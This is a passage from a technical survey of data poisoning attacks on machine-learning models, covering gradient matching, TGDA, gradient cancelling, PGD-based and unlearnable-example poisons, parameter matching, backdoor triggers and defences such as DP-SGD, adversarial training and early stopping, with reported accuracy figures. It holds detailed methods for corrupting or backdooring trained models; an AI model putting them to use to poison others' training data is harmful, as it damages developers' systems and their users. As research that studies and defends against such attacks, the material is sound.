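To increase p·a in gradient matching, the attacker changes a poison's features along (∇x∇w ℓ)a, where ℓ is the poison's own loss. The hypergradient contains the same two factors with the inverse Hessian between them. Gradient matching leaves out the inverse Hessian, so it ignores how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when each parameter changes.

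The method also assumes that gradients aligned at the clean model will stay aligned as the victim trains. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that nothing guarantees this, and that aligned gradients may not produce the desired result after retraining. They adapted the method to availability poisoning by replacing the target's loss with a reversed loss on clean data, which is low when the model gives the true classes a low probability. With poisons equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, the adapted attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, by 6.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

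### Total gradient descent ascent

Lowering a model's overall accuracy is harder than changing one prediction, because the poisons have to outweigh the clean data's influence on predictions for thousands of inputs. The back-gradient attack had worked on small subsets of MNIST, but it optimised poisons one at a time. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran it on the full dataset against a convolutional network. The attack took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

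The paper's own attack, *total gradient descent ascent* (TGDA), keeps the inverse Hessian but doesn't require training to finish first. It computes the hypergradient formula at the model's current parameters, updates the poisons by one step, trains the model for 20 steps, and repeats. It uses the conjugate gradient method to compute the product with the inverse Hessian. The hypergradient is only approximate because training hasn't converged.

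TGDA also changes what the attacker optimises, adjusting the parameters of a separate neural network that takes ordinary training images with their labels and alters the images but not the labels. The network can therefore produce all the poisons in one pass, and allowing more of them doesn't increase the running time. The attacker first trains the network to reproduce its input, so that the poisons resemble clean images, but sets no strict perturbation budget.

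With 3 per cent poisons, TGDA lowered the accuracy of the convolutional MNIST network by 1.11 points in 75 hours. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.95 to 89.41 per cent in 162 hours on eight graphics processors, roughly doubling the error rate. On the same network, flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.16 points, and a version of MetaPoison adapted to reduce overall accuracy lowered it by 2.05.

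### Gradient cancelling

In 2023, Lu and colleagues found signs that TGDA was missing more harmful models. TGDA had changed the parameters of the convolutional MNIST network by 74 per cent of their original size. When the researchers used a gradient to choose a change and overwrote the parameters directly, a change of 50 per cent was enough to lower accuracy by 24.78 points. An attacker who can only add data can't overwrite parameters, but can use such a damaged model as a target when crafting that data.

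*Gradient cancelling* is a refinement of Koh and colleagues' decoy attack, with the damaged parameters as the decoy. At those parameters, the poisons' training gradient should cancel that of the clean data:

minimise ½‖g_clean + ε·g_poison‖₂²

The two gradients are averages, and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean points. The attack doesn't retrain the model while making the poisons, and it doesn't need an inverse Hessian. But a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that training from a random start will reach the damaged parameters, so Lu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch to measure the damage.

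They also worked out how many poisons a given goal requires. Take two-class logistic regression with damaged weights w, and let t be a poison's score under w, counted as positive if w classifies the poison correctly. The dot product of w with the gradient of the poison's loss is −t/(1 + eᵗ). A correctly classified poison therefore contributes a negative amount, but never less than about −0.28, because a larger t means more extreme features but also a more confident model, which makes the loss less steep.

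The clean points usually contribute a positive amount at damaged weights, because those weights misclassify many of them. If their average contribution is 0.14, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28, or half, as many poisons as clean points, whatever the poisons' design. By contrast, an arbitrarily small share of poisons is enough for least-squares regression if the features and responses are unbounded.

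For a neural network, passing the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues proved a bound for ten classes that was about four times lower than the two-class threshold, but they used the two-class threshold in their ten-class tests because it predicted the results better. By that threshold, reproducing the damaged ResNet-18 would take 1.29 poisons for every clean image. An attacker can still do much of the damage with far fewer. The damaged parameters lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, and 3 per cent poisons lowered it by 13.73.

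The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 3 per cent poisons. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Gradient matching | TGDA | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 3.33 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 2.82 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 2.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
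| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 6.01 | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 5.53 | 4.42 | 13.22 |

Gradient cancelling's advantage comes partly from poisons with extreme values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy on MNIST shrank to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional network. Adding the SEVER filter reduced the convolutional network's drop to 4.36 points, still about four times the drop TGDA caused without a filter.

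### Fixed feature extractors

Freezing most of a network makes feature collision easier but makes it harder to lower overall accuracy with natural-looking images. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which only a linear output layer was trained on the poisoned data. The frozen extractor was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images in one test and a larger network pre-trained on ImageNet in the other. The task in both tests was to classify CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 1,500 poisons (3 per cent).

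| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient cancelling, limited | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| TGDA, no limits | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| TGDA, limited | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 33.45 |

Without limits on the poisons, gradient cancelling did far more damage here than against the fully trained ResNet-18. But the poisons were meaningless noise, with values up to about 100 times larger than in clean images, so a simple filter would catch them. The limited versions clipped the poisons to the range of values in clean images and penalised any difference from a real image.

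*Feature matching*, which Lu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, recovers some of the lost damage in two steps. It first uses gradient cancelling to find harmful points in feature space, as if the attacker could insert features directly. It then searches for images with those features, using much the same objective as feature collision. A lower β lets the images differ more from real ones. With the ImageNet extractor, about a tenth of the poisons had abnormally large values, so the highest figures in the table are partly due to poisons that a filter could detect.

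### Bilevel solvers in 2026

Researchers have also continued to look for ways to compute the hypergradient itself with less computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaced the conjugate gradient method in TGDA with *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (KFAC). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, KFAC approximates the layer's part of the Hessian with two matrices of a million entries each, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. The attacker can invert the two matrices separately. The method ignores interactions between layers.

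To show how much accuracy cruder approximations lose, Liao and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 500 parameters to 100 data points. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, gave a relative error of 0.49 in the inverse Hessian. Ten conjugate gradient steps reduced the error to 0.078, and KFAC reduced it to 0.0076. The test favoured KFAC, whose structure exactly matches the Hessian of a linear regression.

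In poisoning tests with 3 per cent poisons, KFAC made TGDA both faster and more damaging:

| Model and data | Fall in accuracy, TGDA | Fall in accuracy, with KFAC | Hours, TGDA | Hours, with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

Liao and colleagues didn't compare their attack with gradient cancelling, an earlier attack. For logistic regression, gradient cancelling did about twice as much damage, even with clipped poisons. For the MNIST network, the damage from their attack was between that of gradient cancelling with and without clipping. A more accurate hypergradient therefore helps, but choosing a harmful model in advance may help as much or more.

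Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, combine a chosen harmful model with gradient matching to attack *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The first stage finds a world model that leads to bad plans but stays close to the real dynamics, using a bilevel method that needs only first derivatives. The second stage picks the recorded transitions that disagree most with this harmful model and changes their next states so that their training gradient points from the clean model towards the harmful one.

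Hu and colleagues report that poisoning a small fraction of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced performance on simulated control tasks. In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's architecture, initial weights and training loss. The attacker also made most of the changes directly to the model's internal encoding of each state. Someone who can alter only raw camera images would have to find images that produce those encodings. The attack evaded several filters, but none of them had been designed to counter it.

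### Sensitivity to test conditions

These results are hard to compare because the tests differ in many ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues addressed this in a 2021 benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, and found that the success of poisoning attacks is very sensitive to test conditions. A high success rate in an attack's original paper is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a system trained differently.

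The size of the training set is one such condition. In 2022, Lu and colleagues kept the share of poisons at 3 per cent while increasing the number of training images of the digits 1 and 7. Both the SVM attack of 2012 and the back-gradient attack became less effective as the training set grew. An attack tested on 1,000 images may therefore look stronger than it would on 60,000, even with the same percentage of poisons. A small test also doesn't show how long an attack that makes its poisons one by one would take on a larger training set.

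Results can vary even for the same attack on the same dataset. TGDA lowered the accuracy of a convolutional CIFAR-10 network by 4.29 points in the 2022 study, but by 2.04 in Liao and colleagues' tests. The networks' accuracy before the attack also differed, at 69.44 per cent in the 2022 study and 64.30 per cent in the later tests. Liao and colleagues' improved attack lowered accuracy by 3.44 points, which is more than TGDA did in their tests but less than it did in the 2022 study, so its advantage is clear only within their experiment.

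### Gradient shaping

All these attacks act through the gradients that the victim computes during training, so a defender can intervene there without identifying the poisons. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. In one experiment, they took 10,800 clothing images and added 100 images of dresses with a coat faintly overlaid. The poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones. The difference was greater when the poisons were introduced to an already trained model, because it fitted the clean data and the gradients on that data were small. The poisoned gradients also tended to point in different directions from the clean ones.

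*Gradient shaping* limits both differences. Hong and colleagues tested it with *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), a training method designed to protect privacy. DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient to a set limit if it is longer, then adds random noise. With a limit of 1, a clean gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged and a poisoned one of length 10 shrinks to 1. The poisoned example then moves the parameters twice as far as the clean one, instead of 20 times as far.

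In Hong and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped feature collision with a single poison. It forced attackers who used feature collision with many poisons to insert more of them. It did little against one strong attack on general accuracy, which Hong and colleagues describe as unrealistic. Limiting gradient length is also unlikely to be enough against gradient matching, because many poisons with short gradients can still push the model in the same harmful direction.

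Clipping and noise also affect what the model learns from clean data, so DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy, and more noise lowers it further. Accuracy probably falls most on rare but genuine examples, since they too tend to have long gradients. Hong and colleagues found some protection from poisoning even at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. A developer who wants protection only from poisoning may therefore be able to use less noise, and lose less accuracy, than one who also needs privacy.

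## Can an attack made for test inputs corrupt training?

Gradient matching and related methods simplify the hypergradient, but they still estimate how a poison will change the victim's parameters. An attacker could skip that estimate by running PGD against a trained model, as in an evasion attack, and putting the altered images into a training set with their correct labels. According to Fowl's doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers had believed that this would make a poor availability attack.

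### The argument against it

One argument is that images altered by an evasion attack should be harmless as training data. The attack raises the loss of a model whose parameters are fixed, but training on the altered images changes the parameters to lower the loss on exactly those images. Adversarial training seems to confirm this, since it uses PGD examples throughout and usually produces a model that is harder to fool and only somewhat less accurate on clean data.

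The first two steps are correct, but the third doesn't follow, because a low loss on altered images doesn't guarantee a low loss on unaltered ones. Suppose each image has a label y of +1 or −1 and two features, shape and texture. Shape equals y in 80 per cent of images and −y in the rest. Texture is always 0.1y. To fit every training image, a linear model must rely mainly on texture.

Now suppose the attacker changes texture by up to 0.2, which is enough to turn 0.1y into −0.1y, and leaves the labels alone. A model that fits the altered images perfectly must again rely on texture, but it learns that a negative texture means y = +1. Its training loss falls close to zero, as the argument predicts, but it gets every clean test image wrong. A model that used only shape would have been right 80 per cent of the time. Random changes of ±0.2 would make texture noisier but leave its average at 0.1y,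 so they wouldn't reverse its relationship to y.

Adversarial training avoids this outcome because it recomputes the changes against the current model. If the model starts to associate negative texture with y = +1, the next round of changes pushes texture the other way, so neither association predicts the label for long. Fowl points out that a model trained on poisons only has to fit one fixed set of altered images.

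### PGD examples as poisons

Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on real images in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They trained a network on clean data, fixed its parameters, and ran 250 steps of PGD on every image in the CIFAR-10 training set, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. They also applied differentiable data augmentation while making the poisons, so that the changes would survive the random image transformations many developers use in training. The victim then trained a network from scratch. The attacker did not know this network's architecture, initial weights or training procedure.

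The untargeted version of the attack raises the loss for the true class. The *class-targeted* version lowers the loss for a wrong class chosen by a fixed rule. For example, it might push every dog image towards "frog" and every frog image towards "ship". Both versions keep each image's original label.

The class-targeted poisons lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.56 to 6.25 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The network still fitted the poisoned training images almost perfectly. Random noise within the same limit left the accuracy at 90.52 per cent, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the damage. Models trained on the poisons often misclassified even the clean originals of their own training images. The untargeted version was less dependable, and Fowl and colleagues give figures for one of the better sets of poisons they made with it.

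Two earlier attacks had tried to do the same thing by following training more closely. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a second network to generate noise for each image. They updated this generator by simulating a training step of the victim on noisy images and measuring the result on clean ones. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, alternated between training a network and adjusting the noise to make its training loss as low as possible. (This is Hanxun Huang, not the W. Ronny Huang of *MetaPoison*.) The table shows each study's results on CIFAR-10 when every training image was altered:

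| Change to the training images | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.56% | 90.52% |
| Noise from a trained generator (Feng) | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| Loss-lowering noise, different for each image (Huang) | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Loss-lowering noise, the same for each class (Huang) | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Class-targeted PGD (Fowl) | 94.56% | 6.25% |

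Feng and colleagues used a smaller network, so their row is not directly comparable with the others. But Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, later tested several poisons on the same ResNet-18 and found a similar order. Accuracy was 8.15 per cent with their version of the PGD poison, 32.83 per cent with Huang and colleagues' noise made for each image, and 19.19 per cent with the noise made for each class.

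PGD poisons are also easier to make. The attacker needs only one trained network and can alter images one at a time as they arrive. Fowl reports that training a noise generator takes five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets, and that Huang and colleagues' method needs the whole training set at once.

The attack also works on other datasets. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) ran it with a larger limit of 25/255. It reduced accuracy from 96.1 to 9.7 per cent on the house-number images of SVHN, from 77.4 to 7.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 62.1 to 21.8 per cent on part of ImageNet. A variant of Huang and colleagues' noise was stronger on the ImageNet images, reducing accuracy to 9.2 per cent.

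### Strong attacks and strong poisons

The attacks that work best for evasion do not always make the best poisons. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, poisons made with PGD left a ResNet-18 with 6.25 per cent accuracy. Poisons made with FGSM, a weaker evasion attack that takes a single step, left it with 76.35 per cent, but those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is strong at evasion, still left it with 48.40 per cent. The Carlini–Wagner result may be due to the function the attack minimises, which normally reaches zero as soon as the wrong class has the highest logit, whereas PGD keeps strengthening the wrong class after that point.

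The number of steps might also explain an earlier failure. Huang and colleagues tried 20 steps of PGD and concluded that noise of this kind that differed from image to image could not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and found that it could, though they partly credit data augmentation.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore measured each set of changes in two ways. They counted how many of the altered images fooled a separately trained ResNet-18, and then trained a new ResNet-18 on the images to see how much accuracy it lost. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

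| Change to the images | Altered images that fool a clean-trained network | Accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 14.24% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 83.90% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 95.55% | 8.15% |
| Gradient-sign attack with momentum, 250 steps | 48.70% | 12.36% |
| Colour shifts, warping and pixel changes combined | 100.00% | 80.00% |
| One random pattern for each class | 8.35% | 11.64% |

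With PGD, more steps improve both the attack and the poison. The ten-step attack fools the model on surprisingly few images, which suggests that it didn't use its full perturbation budget. If so, some of the apparent benefit of extra steps comes from larger changes to the images.

Across different kinds of change, a high success rate in evasion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong poison. The combined attack on colour, shape and pixels fools the trained network on every image, yet a network trained on those images still reaches 80 per cent accuracy. The random patterns fool the trained network on only 8.35 per cent of images, about as many as it might get wrong anyway, but they harm training nearly as much as 250 steps of PGD.

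### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the PGD result. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For images x with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is *non-robust*.

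In the earlier example, with equally many images in each class, the average for shape is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the attacker can also change shape by 0.2, the average falls to 0.4, so shape is robust. Texture has to be multiplied by 10 to give it a variance of 1. Its average is then 1, so it is more useful than shape. But a change of 0.2 also becomes a change of 2, which lowers the average to −1, so texture is not robust. Ordinary training favors features only for their usefulness, so the model relies on texture.

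Ilyas and colleagues argue that real image datasets contain many such features, which predict the class but which people don't notice. To test this, they picked a new class for each training image, made a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigned the image to that class, and then labelled the image with it. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog with the label "frog". Yet a network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, so the small changes must have contained information about the new classes.

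Fowl and colleagues' poisons are the same kind of image but keep their original label. A poisoned dog has a dog's shape, a frog's non-robust features and the label "dog", so the network learns to associate frog features with dogs. In a clean picture of a frog, the shape then points to "frog" and the non-robust features point to "dog". The 6.25 per cent accuracy suggests that the non-robust features usually determine the prediction. Learning this wrong association explains how a network can do worse than guessing.

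Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation by changing only the poisons' labels. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent when they used the output probabilities of the network that made the poisons as labels, and to 78.98 per cent when they used only that network's top class. This is strong evidence that the images contain usable information about the wrong class. Relabelling isn't a practical defence, because the victim doesn't have the attacker's network and would need clean data to train a similar one.

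The same conflict between faint patterns and clearer ones occurs in relabelled data. In one of Ilyas and colleagues' datasets, a fixed rule determines the new class, so a dog's shape always comes with the label "frog" and could mislead the network about clean dogs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) concludes from this dataset that networks can learn the faint, non-robust features even when the clearer, robust ones point to the wrong answer.

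The same paper argues that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features directly, and calls them *adversarial bugs*. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such examples could exist and cited some by Nakkiran, from which a network cannot learn anything that carries over to clean images. An adversarial bug would fool a trained model without teaching a new one to associate the wrong features with a class, so it should be a weak poison. This might explain why the combined attack on colour, shape and pixels did little damage in training, though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test for it.

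Random patterns don't come from any class, so non-robust features can't explain the damage they do, but a simpler cause is enough. If every dog in the training set has the same faint pattern, the pattern predicts the label perfectly, and the network can fit the label without learning much about what dogs look like. Test images lack the pattern, so the network classifies them poorly. One of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' most effective poisons used a pattern of four coloured squares for each class. It reduced accuracy to 11.45 per cent and needed no gradient.

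Noise that differs from image to image can provide a similar shortcut. When Feng and colleagues gave their poisoned networks only the noise, the networks still predicted the correct labels 73 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

### Sparse changes as poisons

All this evidence concerns faint changes spread over the whole image, and there is much less evidence on sparse changes. Fowl and colleagues compared PGD, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 25 poisons and Yu and Sakuma compared eight, but none of these limits the number of changed pixels. These studies therefore do not directly support the claim that saliency-map methods suit poisoning.

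In the closest result, Huang and colleagues report that their noise still works when they confine it to a small patch of the image. But JSMA changes scattered pixels rather than a single patch, and their noise lowers the loss instead of raising it.

The explanations above suggest that JSMA examples could work as poisons in some cases but not others. JSMA aims at a chosen class, so an attacker could choose that class by the same fixed rule as in class-targeted PGD. If the changed pixels contain features of that class, a network trained on them might learn to associate those features with the wrong label. However, JSMA normally stops at the first misclassification, which may be too early to make a strong poison, and its changes are easy to notice. A proper test would retrain models on JSMA examples and on PGD examples that are equally hard to detect, then compare the damage.

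A saliency map has no built-in advantage here because, like PGD, it leaves out the effect of the altered image on training.

### Unlearnable examples

Huang and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. Their *unlearnable examples* contain noise that makes an image easier for the network, so that its loss is close to zero from early in training. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
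2. Change the noise with PGD, but subtract the sign of the gradient instead of adding it, so that the loss falls.
3. Repeat both steps until the network's training error is below a set threshold.

As in logistic regression, an image that the model already classifies with near certainty hardly changes the weights, so the model learns little from the rest of the image.

Noise made to raise the loss and noise made to lower it can both ruin training, because either kind lets the victim's network fit the labels in a way that fails on clean images. This loss is computed on the network used to make the noise, which is separate from the one the victim trains.

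The noise was made with a ResNet-18 but also worked on other networks. On CIFAR-10, noise made for each image left a ResNet-50 with 18.89 per cent accuracy and a DenseNet-121 with 20.25 per cent. VGG-11, an older design, reached 29.00 per cent. Noise made for each class lowered accuracy more in nearly every test, but it is easier to discover because the same pattern appears in many images.

Huang and colleagues intended the method to protect people whose photographs are collected without permission, so the "attacker" is the owner of the data. To test it on faces, they altered the training photographs of 50 people in a set that also included photographs of 10,525 other people. A system trained on this set recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else.

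The protection was weaker against face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system could learn to compare faces from the thousands of people whose photographs were unaltered, and could still verify the 50 protected people fairly well. Verification fell close to chance only when Huang and colleagues altered the entire training set. Someone who protects their own photographs may therefore avoid becoming a known class in a recognition system, but a system that compares two faces may still be able to identify them.

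### A small share of clean data

Poisons of this kind lose most of their effect when the victim also trains on clean data. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned 80 per cent of the training images and left the rest unaltered, the network reached 88.23 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.90 per cent for a network trained on the clean 20 per cent alone. The poisoned images therefore neither harmed the model nor helped it much.

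Huang and colleagues found the same when 80 per cent of the training images were unlearnable examples. Accuracy was 86.85 per cent with the altered images and 84.30 per cent without them. This is close to success for a data owner who wants only to stop others from benefiting, but a failure for an attacker who wants to damage a model, and few attackers can alter every image in a victim's training set. Gradient cancelling did much more harm with 3 per cent poisons in mostly clean training data, but those poisons could take extreme values.

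Yu and Sakuma suggest why clean data are such an obstacle. The attacker wants the model to have a high loss on clean images, but training on clean images lowers the loss on images from the same source. They present this as a hypothesis, and report that simply adding clean images to the attacker's bilevel problem did not produce an effective attack.

The *parameter matching attack* defines its goal in terms of model parameters rather than loss. It trains a deliberately bad "destination" model on a mix of clean images and images with random wrong labels. It trains a second model on the same clean images plus the poisons, which are correctly labeled. After each training step, it adjusts the poisons to bring the second model's parameters closer to the destination model's. Gradient matching also steers training in a chosen direction, but this attack's target changes throughout training.

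The attacker doesn't need the victim's clean images and can use others of the same kind. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different shares of poisoned images, all with a limit of 25/255. Training on only clean images gave 94.1 per cent.

| Poison | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Confuse | 92.9 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 14.8 |
| Unlearnable examples | 91.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 19.2 |
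| Class-targeted PGD | 91.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 8.2 |
| Parameter matching | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 19.4 |

When 80 per cent of the training images are poisoned, parameter matching is the only attack in the table that clearly does more harm than the loss of useful data alone. Its victim would probably get a better model by discarding the poisoned images.

The attack needs large changes, though. With the usual limit of 8/255, it left 90.9 per cent accuracy even when 80 per cent of the images were poisoned. The 25/255 limit allows changes of about a tenth of the full pixel range, so people would probably notice them at least sometimes. The attack also had little effect when 20 per cent of the images were poisoned, leaving 88.4 per cent accuracy. Yu and Sakuma argue that 40 per cent is not too much to require, because a victim who could collect enough clean data to dilute the poisons further would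 hardly need the protected data. Their argument is reasonable for an owner protecting a large dataset, but not for an outsider who can alter only a few images.

### Defences

Adversarial training is a natural defence if the damage comes from non-robust features, because it discourages the network from using them. In the two-feature example, a model trained against changes of 0.2 would have to ignore texture and rely on shape, which the poisoning left intact. It would classify 80 per cent of clean images correctly instead of none.

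The results on real images are similar. Adversarial training raised accuracy on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poisons from 6.25 to 83.01 per cent, and Huang and colleagues report 79 per cent for unlearnable examples. Both figures are well below the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data, but adversarial training would probably cause some of that loss even without poisons.

An attacker who expects adversarial training can prepare for it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that ordinary unlearnable noise makes the loss low on the noisy image, but that an adversarial change to the image can still raise it considerably, which leaves an adversarially trained network something to learn. The paper's method uses noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst adversarial change. This adds a third level to the optimisation, since the attacker lowers the loss over both the noise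 and the parameters while a simulated adversary raises it.

Parameter matching also resisted adversarial training better. In Yu and Sakuma's tests, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 19.4 to 44.9 per cent when all the images were poisoned, and from 60.2 to 63.4 per cent when 80 per cent of them were. The larger changes to the images may be part of the reason, because training against small changes doesn't remove features that only larger ones can reverse.

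Early stopping means keeping the version of a model that does best on a separate validation set. It takes almost no computation compared with adversarial training, and developers often do it even when they suspect no attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on the 250-step PGD poisons reached 57.30 per cent accuracy at the eighth pass through the data, then fell to 8.15 per cent by the end. The network evidently learned some genuine features first. They used the test set to choose the best pass, so a real developer might do slightly worse, and one whose validation images were also poisoned might not notice the problem.

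Early stopping also changes which poisons look strongest. Accuracy peaked at 33.77 per cent with unlearnable examples, so they were more effective than PGD poisons when the developer stopped training at the best moment. The pattern of four coloured squares was more effective still, with a peak of 24.51 per cent. Poisons that the network fitted sooner generally had lower peaks, presumably because the network had less time to learn anything else. Most of the earlier comparisons used only final accuracy, which therefore overstates the advantage of PGD poisons.

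Yu and Sakuma tried several other defences against parameter matching. Stronger data augmentation changed accuracy by only a few points when 80 per cent of the training data was poisoned. *Orthogonal projection*, which trains a model without its most predictive features, lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 47.2 per cent, presumably because it removed useful features along with the poisoned ones.

The most effective defence tested was to train a separate model on each source of data and check its accuracy on clean images. A model trained only on poisons is very inaccurate, so this method detected the poisoned sources every time. It requires extra training and a trusted set of clean images. It would probably work less well if an attacker had mixed poisons into every source, because a modest share of clean images can hide the effect of most poisons on accuracy.

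## Attacks that do not fit the division neatly

An attack that uses one altered file or one bad training point is easy to classify by whether the model's parameters are fixed or still being fitted. It is harder to classify an attack that has two stages, or one that targets a system that keeps learning after deployment, accepts gradients in place of data, or stores photographs without training on them.

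### Backdoors

A backdoor needs both a corrupted model and a later input that carries the trigger. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an attack by Chen and colleagues on face recognition, in which a small number of altered training photographs caused the model to treat a particular pair of glasses as one person's face.

In a backdoor attack, planting the trigger is poisoning because the model's parameters are still changing. Wearing the glasses that act as the trigger changes the input to a finished model, as in evasion, but it works only because of the earlier poisoning. Asking whether the parameters are still changing therefore classifies each step, but not the attack as a whole.

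Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put both steps into one optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an input x and parameters θ together:

minimise ℓ(x, t; θ), with x within ε of the original input and θ within δ of the original model

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The limit δ restricts how much the model's predictions on other inputs may change, not how much its weights may change. The problem becomes evasion if δ is zero, because the model must stay as it was, and poisoning if ε is zero, because the input must stay as it was. In a backdoor attack, a single change, the trigger, must work on many inputs and always lead to the same class.

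Pang and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between two steps: improving the input with PGD while the model is fixed, and retraining the model on its original data mixed with copies of the altered input. This usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds. Their attacker supplies the whole model, for example as a pre-trained network that a developer downloads from an untrusted source, and so has far more power than an attacker who can only add a few training points.

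They tested the method on CIFAR-10, 20 classes of ImageNet, traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions, and found that the two kinds of change reinforce each other in two ways. First, a small amount of either can replace a large amount of the other. On the traffic signs, 5 per cent of the pixel change that evasion alone required removed about 48 per cent of the errors that poisoning alone caused on other images. But poisoning alone lowered accuracy on those images by only 0.27 percentage points, so the difference was about 0.13 points.

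Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. For the poisoned model to misclassify an unaltered input, its decision boundary has to bulge out around that input, and any other inputs inside the bulge change class too. Moving the input slightly towards the boundary allows a shallower bulge. Making a shallow bulge 10 per cent lower reduces its volume by about 19 per cent in three dimensions and by more than 99 per cent in 99 dimensions. For images, which have thousands of dimensions, the same calculation predicts that the side effects almost disappear, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

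Combining the two attacks also makes them stronger. On the skin lesions, evasion with a fifth of its full pixel change gave the wrong class an average confidence of about 0.25, and poisoning with a fifth of its full side effects gave about 0.4. The joint attack, which used both allowances, gave more than 0.8. Some gain is expected from using two allowances instead of one, but this is more than the sum of the separate figures.

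The joint attack also weakened adversarial retraining, a standard defence. After Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned skin-lesion model this way, ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time with changes of up to 0.03. The input optimised together with the model still succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time, with a change of at most 0.001. A model can therefore do well in a PGD test and still contain a backdoor-like fault.

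### Models that learn from the inputs they classify

*Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to help it handle conditions such as snow or blur that were missing from its training data. An attacker can therefore submit altered inputs that change the model's answers to other users. These are test inputs, but the attack is poisoning because the model is updated on them. The attacker can be an ordinary user, with no access to the original training set and no control over labels.

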